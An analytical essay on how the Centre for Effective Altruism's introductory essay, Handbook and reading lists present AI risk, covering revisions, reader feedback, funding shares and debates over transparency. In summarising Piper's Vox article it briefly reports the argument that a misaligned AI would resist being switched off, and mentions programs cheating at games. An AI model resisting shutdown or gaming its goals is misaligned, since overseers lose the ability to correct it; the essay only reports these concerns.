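In August 2022, one Forum reader criticised the essay's use of the word "beings". The reader wrote that calling an AI system a being might alienate or confuse newcomers, and that an introductory article had no room for the background they would need. The essay still uses the word. The same reader found it redundant to say that the Center for Human-Compatible AI aimed at "human-compatible" AI. CEA later changed that sentence, which now refers to development "in which furthering human values is central".

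Most complaints were about structure. In the comments on Clifford's announcement, Rafael Ruiz found it odd to give the examples before the values, especially in a movement whose projects might change radically. Another reader, Jeroen_W, disagreed, saying that outsiders mostly want to know what effective altruism does. James Herbert passed on the views of the translator who had wondered why the examples were there at all. When shown the old essay, the translator preferred it as "a better read" that answered some key questions more directly and with more nuance. This is one person's opinion, but CEA had particularly asked to hear from people who, like the translator, had known little about effective altruism beforehand. CEA answered neither point in the thread, and the examples still come first.

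Three people also asked why the essay called effective altruism a "project", a word Ruiz thought suggested something inside one organisation. They got no reply either. The first sentence on the main site no longer uses the word.

CEA did respond to a reader who had trouble telling the levels of heading apart and suggested having newcomers say what they were thinking as they read. It promised a table of contents and said it had already run such sessions while writing.

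The longest exchange was about pandemics, but it also bears on AI. The capture compared deaths from COVID-19 with deaths from terrorism since 2011. A reader objected that this set one extreme event against an average. The same chart for 2009 to 2019 would show no COVID-19 deaths and make the disease look unimportant. Another reader added that the method could just as easily make AI risk look negligible. CEA first pointed to a footnote, then proposed edits. The later text covers 50 years and includes the 40 million deaths from HIV/AIDS. A similar fix isn't possible for AI because the catastrophe in question has never happened, so the AI passage has to rely on forecasts and a count of researchers.

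### An ageing text in two places

In the announcement, Clifford expected further versions "in the coming year or two". CEA updated the AI passage on the main site, but the surviving copies show only that the change came between 25 August 2022 and 4 November 2026. The phrase "Olympiad-level" suggests the second half of that period, since Google DeepMind first announced a medal-standard score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. Other parts of the page are later still, since they use the name Coefficient Giving, which Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025.

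The redesign of May 2025 would have been a natural time to revise the AI passage. While planning it, Hasselblad wrote that the site should feel "more human and up-to-date". *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025), CEA's notice of the launch, names a better understanding of effective altruism as the main goal. Neither mentions the AI passage. The essay also uses the name Coefficient Giving, so somebody edited it at least six months after the redesign. The passage seems most likely to have been updated in 2025 or 2026, and there is no sign of an update in 2023.

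CEA did not update the Forum copy, which in October 2026 still described the leading systems as capable of "limited conversation" and "basic coding". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, where length is the working time a skilled human needs. In March 2025, that length was about an hour on METR's largely software-based tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. At that rate, even "advanced coding" will soon describe the systems poorly.

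A reader pointed out in a comment on the Forum copy that the list of abilities was out of date and that the number of researchers had grown on both sides. McAleese's second count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), found about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The main site's "few thousand" is higher still, so either the field kept growing fast or CEA now uses a broader definition.

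The ratio may have changed little. If there are 3,000 alignment researchers and 300,000 to a million others, there are between 100 and 333 others for each alignment researcher, a range that includes the 2022 figure of 133. But the absolute number of alignment researchers matters more to someone deciding whether to join the field. If it rose from 300 to 3,000, the essay's rule of logarithmic returns implies that one more researcher now adds about a tenth as much as before, unless the problem has become more important. One commenter below the Forum copy, who was trying to move into alignment research, wrote that the figure of a few hundred researchers "really highlights how neglected this problem is".

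## Reading lists, the Handbook and the dispute over how much to say about AI

Besides the essay, the site recommended nine *Featured articles*. Only one was directly about AI, Kelsey Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, written for the news site Vox. Two others were related: Karnofsky's *This can't go on*, which belongs to a series largely about AI, and Benjamin Todd's general case for reducing existential risks.

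In the article, published on 21 December 2018, Piper answers questions a sceptical reader might ask. Piper argues that a capable system with a badly chosen goal could do enormous harm without malice, because people are bad at specifying exactly what they want, and that such a system would have reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. The old EA Concepts entry included neither argument.

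The Vox article's argument has held up better than its examples. In 2018, most of the available examples of AI pursuing the wrong goal were programs that cheated at games. A newcomer who reads only this article in 2026 learns why people worried when there were few examples, but not what current systems can do or how they misbehave. The EA Handbook links to the same article, and in July 2025 two readers reported that Vox's paywall had stopped them from reading it. Other readers posted a link to an archived copy.

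Below the nine articles is a list of about a hundred more. Ten appear from their titles to be about AI, and no title on the list contains a date later than 2020. By contrast, in May 2025, 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025) included opposing views on timing that were both less than a year old. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, argues that human-level AI is coming much sooner than many expect, while Ege Erdil argued in April 2025 that it is several decades away. The 80,000 Hours list also warns that Aschenbrenner may underplay how hard alignment is.

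### The Handbook's AI section

People who go further than the articles usually take a course. The *Articles* page advertises a free eight-week online course. Since 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism has suggested the Handbook as the curriculum for introductory programmes, and it compares the Handbook to the textbook for a college course. The Handbook's content on AI therefore probably matters more than the choice of featured articles, at least for people who join the movement.

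*Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition* (Dalton, 2018) described that edition as an overview for people new to effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism concedes in *Our mistakes* that its handbook emphasised the organisation's own longtermist view, focused on risks from AI and contained little about why many people in the movement put global health or animals first.

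The Handbook's fourth edition came out in August 2022, three weeks after the new essay. In *Give us feedback on the new version of the Effective Altruism Handbook!*, Dalton and Rothman (2022) estimated very roughly that 50% of the content covered core principles, 30% longtermism and existential risk, 10% animal welfare and 10% global health. Longtermism and existential risk therefore made up about 60% of the content on particular causes.

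Their two main reasons were that AI takes more explaining than bed nets do and that they wanted to represent people who had been involved for a long time. Their rough research suggested that such people would, on average, give longtermist causes more than 60% of the movement's future resources. They recognized that newcomers might "read the room" and conclude that they were supposed to believe something CEA wasn't saying openly. To counter this, they added criticism of each cause and devoted the seventh chapter to participants' own views.

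Some of the critical material in the Handbook was thin. Its critical piece on longtermism was Denise Melchin's post on not being a longtermist. Melchin herself was "a bit appalled" that the movement had nothing more substantial to offer newcomers. Dalton more or less agreed, and had already asked around for something better.

The AI section's title has changed more than its text. Stafforini's bibliography dates Dalton's *Smarter than us* (2022) to 4 July 2022, and an old copy survives as *6. Smarter than us*. That copy opens with the claim that transformative AI "may well be developed this century" and asks whether we are ready to deal with it safely. The later version, *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*, opens in exactly the same way, as does Dalton's short introductory post, *Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022).

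CEA renamed the chapter after 28 November 2023. It was evidently still called "Smarter than us" that day, when a reader asked why the further-reading post had a different title. Two headings also changed. "The case for focusing on AI risk" became the case for "worrying about risks from artificial intelligence", a slightly more modest claim, since people can worry about a problem without making it their priority. "Strategies for reducing AI risk" became strategies for reducing risks from "unaligned" AI, which leaves out people misusing systems that work as intended.

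The biggest cut was a set of readings on Bayes' rule, which states how far evidence should change a belief. You multiply the odds you gave a claim beforehand by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, if you start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. The 2022 version included the rule as a tool for thinking about AI and many other topics. The current section numbers skip from 3 to 5, and the Bayes' rule readings used to be in section 4. CEA gave no reason for the cut, though it seems to conflict with CEA's stated aim in 2022 of putting thinking tools ahead of causes.

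Two of the present readings date from 2023, so they must be later than the 2022 version. One is an article by Max Roser of Our World in Data on when experts expect human-level AI. The other, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", has many authors, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It warns that companies are turning to general systems that can act and pursue goals on their own, and it includes social harm and malicious use among the risks, alongside loss of control. The Handbook relies here on prominent scientists, most of them outside effective altruism, whereas the old EA Concepts list relied on people already committed to the cause.

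The section also has a reading on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) and an overview of AI governance. Objections are in the optional list, the EA Handbook's *More to explore on 'Risks from Artificial Intelligence'* (2022), which has seven critical pieces that take just under two hours to read in total, by the list's estimates. That is a real improvement on the EA Concepts entry, but someone who does only the required reading can still miss the objections.

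### From "the next few decades" to "the coming decade"

The Handbook's best-known number comes from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022) introduced the charity's long profile of the problem on 29 August 2022. Hilton's overall guess, based on other people's estimates, was that AI had about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years, but Hilton was open to figures as low as 0.5% or well above 50%.

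The Handbook lists the profile but asks course participants to skim only the part on what they can do to help, and allows ten minutes for it. They may therefore read about careers in AI safety without ever seeing the 10% estimate that is meant to justify those careers.

The profile's wording about timing also changed later. Hilton expected substantial progress in AI "in the next few decades", perhaps to the point where machines outperform people at many or all tasks. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, has nearly the same sentence with "in the coming decade", and limits the tasks to economically valuable ones. The new article came out on 24 February 2026, three and a half years after the profile, so the change happened at some point in between.

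Both phrases come from 80,000 Hours. CEA's own opening sentence has used "this century" throughout. The phrases are easy to misattribute to CEA because the Forum also hosts Qureshi's article at a URL in the Handbook's AI section, and because other groups borrow 80,000 Hours' language. For example, Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Safety* repeats "the next few decades" almost word for word.

The two articles are separate pages, which limits the comparison. Hilton wrote a profile of one problem, while Qureshi explains why AI leads to many problems at once, partly using a colleague's earlier draft. But they do differ in urgency. Qureshi thinks AI that can compete with people at most valuable mental work is "surprisingly plausible" within ten years, and argues for preparing even if the chance of a very fast transition is only 10%. Hilton's 10% figure is the chance of a catastrophe, not of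 a fast transition.

"This century" is too vague, since it is compatible with both articles and would be just as true if the technology were two years away or seventy. The main site's current essay, which says that many forecast human-level AI within a decade, already presents AI as more urgent than CEA's own course does.

### The complaint that introductions hide the emphasis on AI

*Should EA Introductions Be More Transparent About the State of Cause Prioritization?* (Lim, 2025) argued that introductions to effective altruism were misleading. Lim wrote that newcomers hear that the movement compares causes impartially, then find that most money and jobs go to AI and biosecurity, and called this a "bait and switch". One example was a fellow member of Lim's university group in Bath, a student interested in plants and conservation who went to an effective altruism conference in London in 2025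 and was surprised that AI seemed to dominate everything. Lim admitted to misleading newcomers in much the same way at recruiting stalls, by mentioning climate change and pandemics before AI.

There is better evidence on attention than on money. About half the organisations at that student conference worked on AI, and about half of those at the larger EA Global conference in London worked on AI, alone or with biosecurity. In the 2024 EA Survey, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave top priority only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a near-term one. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%.

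Lim infers that people shift towards longtermism as they become more involved. That may well be true, but a single survey can't show it, because the same pattern would appear if people who cared about malaria drifted away. Either explanation supports a warning to newcomers, who should expect to change their minds if Lim is right, or to feel out of place if people with other priorities tend to leave.

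The post's complaint centers on funding, and it repeatedly refers to stark disparities but gives no totals. It proposes telling newcomers that "most EA funding and career opportunities" go to AI safety and other longtermist causes. One commenter doubted this, pointing out that GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, still had the most money each year. Another put GiveWell at $200 million a year and Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants at about $35 million.

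Later figures mostly support the commenters. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) estimated that organisations in the movement moved about $2 billion in 2025. About half went to global health and about 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. The share for catastrophic risks had been about 20% the year before. These estimates are rough but consistent with each other, since the shares for Coefficient Giving and for everyone else add up to roughly the right totals.

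The table compares them with two measures of what CEA itself chose to present. The conference figures come from a statement by CEA's chief executive. The first two rows exclude content that was not about a particular cause, and the money rows exclude climate change and uncategorised grants.

| Measure | Existential or catastrophic risk | Global health | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook, 2022 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
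| EA Global main stages, 2023 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| All money moved, 2025 | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Coefficient Giving alone, 2025 | 50% | 35% | 10% |
| Everyone except Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 10% | 70% | 5% |

CEA's teaching material and conferences reflected the priorities of committed members much more than the movement's spending. Someone who judged by the conferences would greatly overestimate AI's share of the money. Funding for catastrophic risks also depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which put about half of its $1 billion into them. That is about $500 million, or five-sixths of the roughly $600 million they received in total.

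Other data are more mixed. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a much smaller funder, put roughly $29 million into AI, or 86% of its 2025 round of about $34 million. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) first reported a steady decline in grants since 2022 and a squeeze on global health funding, but its compiler withdrew some of those conclusions after readers supplied missing data. A quick look at Open Philanthropy's grants did suggest that funding for AI was growing while funding for other long-term risks stayed about the same.

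Lim wanted the introductory course to include a standard resource, updated every year, that showed the funding, the make-up of conferences and the survey results. This is a good idea and would take little work. It would also have required correcting Lim's own sample sentence about where most of the money goes.

### Cause neutrality, principles and the blunt alternative

Several commenters thought the complaint misread cause neutrality. They argued that if people compare causes honestly, a few will get most of the resources, so an uneven split is no evidence of bias. They were right about the principle, but this doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a movement can reach its conclusions fairly and still fail to tell newcomers what they are. One commenter made this point about careers, saying that people who care about education policy should find out early that some kinds of involvement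 are not realistically open to them.

CEA's answer is to put principles first. Zach Robinson, then its new chief executive, wrote in 2024 that "EA is not AI safety" and that the project's value lay more in asking how best to help others than in any fixed answer. But Robinson also expected AI safety to keep getting more attention from CEA than any other cause. A third of EA Global's main-stage content in 2023 was not about any one cause, so the 64% in the table, which covers only content about a specific cause, amounts to about 43% of the whole programme.

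In the statement, CEA is unusually frank about how that emphasis could sustain itself. It consults senior people in the movement about which causes matter most. If they favour existential risk, CEA may invite more people who work on it to the next meeting, and then survey them too. A commenter added that funders' preferences affect who works at CEA and which experts its staff trust, and suggested that CEA explain such practical influences to newcomers early. This suggestion is close to Lim's remedy, though the commenter's concern was donors' influence.

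In February 2022, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda had proposed a much blunter approach in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*. He argued that introductions should drop most of the moral philosophy, because anyone who accepts at least a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within their lifetime, and at least a 0.1% chance of one from biology, already has enough reason to act. The argument does not depend on counting future generations, since a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. But the calculation does not include whether one more person's work would reduce that chance, which is also the weak point of the site's long-term future profile.

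Commenting on the Forum copy of Nanda's post, a critic objected that this kind of pitch left out many effective altruists. Nanda agreed that this was fair but replied that most people who wrote pitches and designed courses were longtermists anyway. If so, the blunt pitch is at least candid. Nanda wanted to recruit people for AI safety and Lim wanted to protect people who might not want to work on it, but both would have told newcomers about the emphasis on AI at the start.

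It is unclear whether bluntness works. A friend of Robinson's spent years promoting AI safety without mentioning effective altruism, but had no success. Robinson dismissed the subject as a delusion of "privileged tech bros" and took it seriously only after spending many hours with people who shared Robinson's values, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the poor. Robinson acknowledges that others may have the opposite experience.

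*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* takes yet another view, that AI changes the movement's whole agenda. It proposes that the movement help society through the transition to artificial general intelligence, including by working on neglected problems such as AI-enabled power grabs and the rights of AI systems. An introduction based on this view could hardly confine AI to one example or chapter.

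The main website did not hide AI in the way Lim described. The 2022 essay included it as one of five worked examples, and the questions and answers below the essay broke down funding by cause, so a careful reader could find the information Lim thought was missing. The complaint applies better to the essay's layout, which gave the five examples similar standing. Readers could not tell from it that AI would take up half the stalls at a conference, and the funding breakdown would, if anything, have led the student from Bath to expect a conference mostly about global health.
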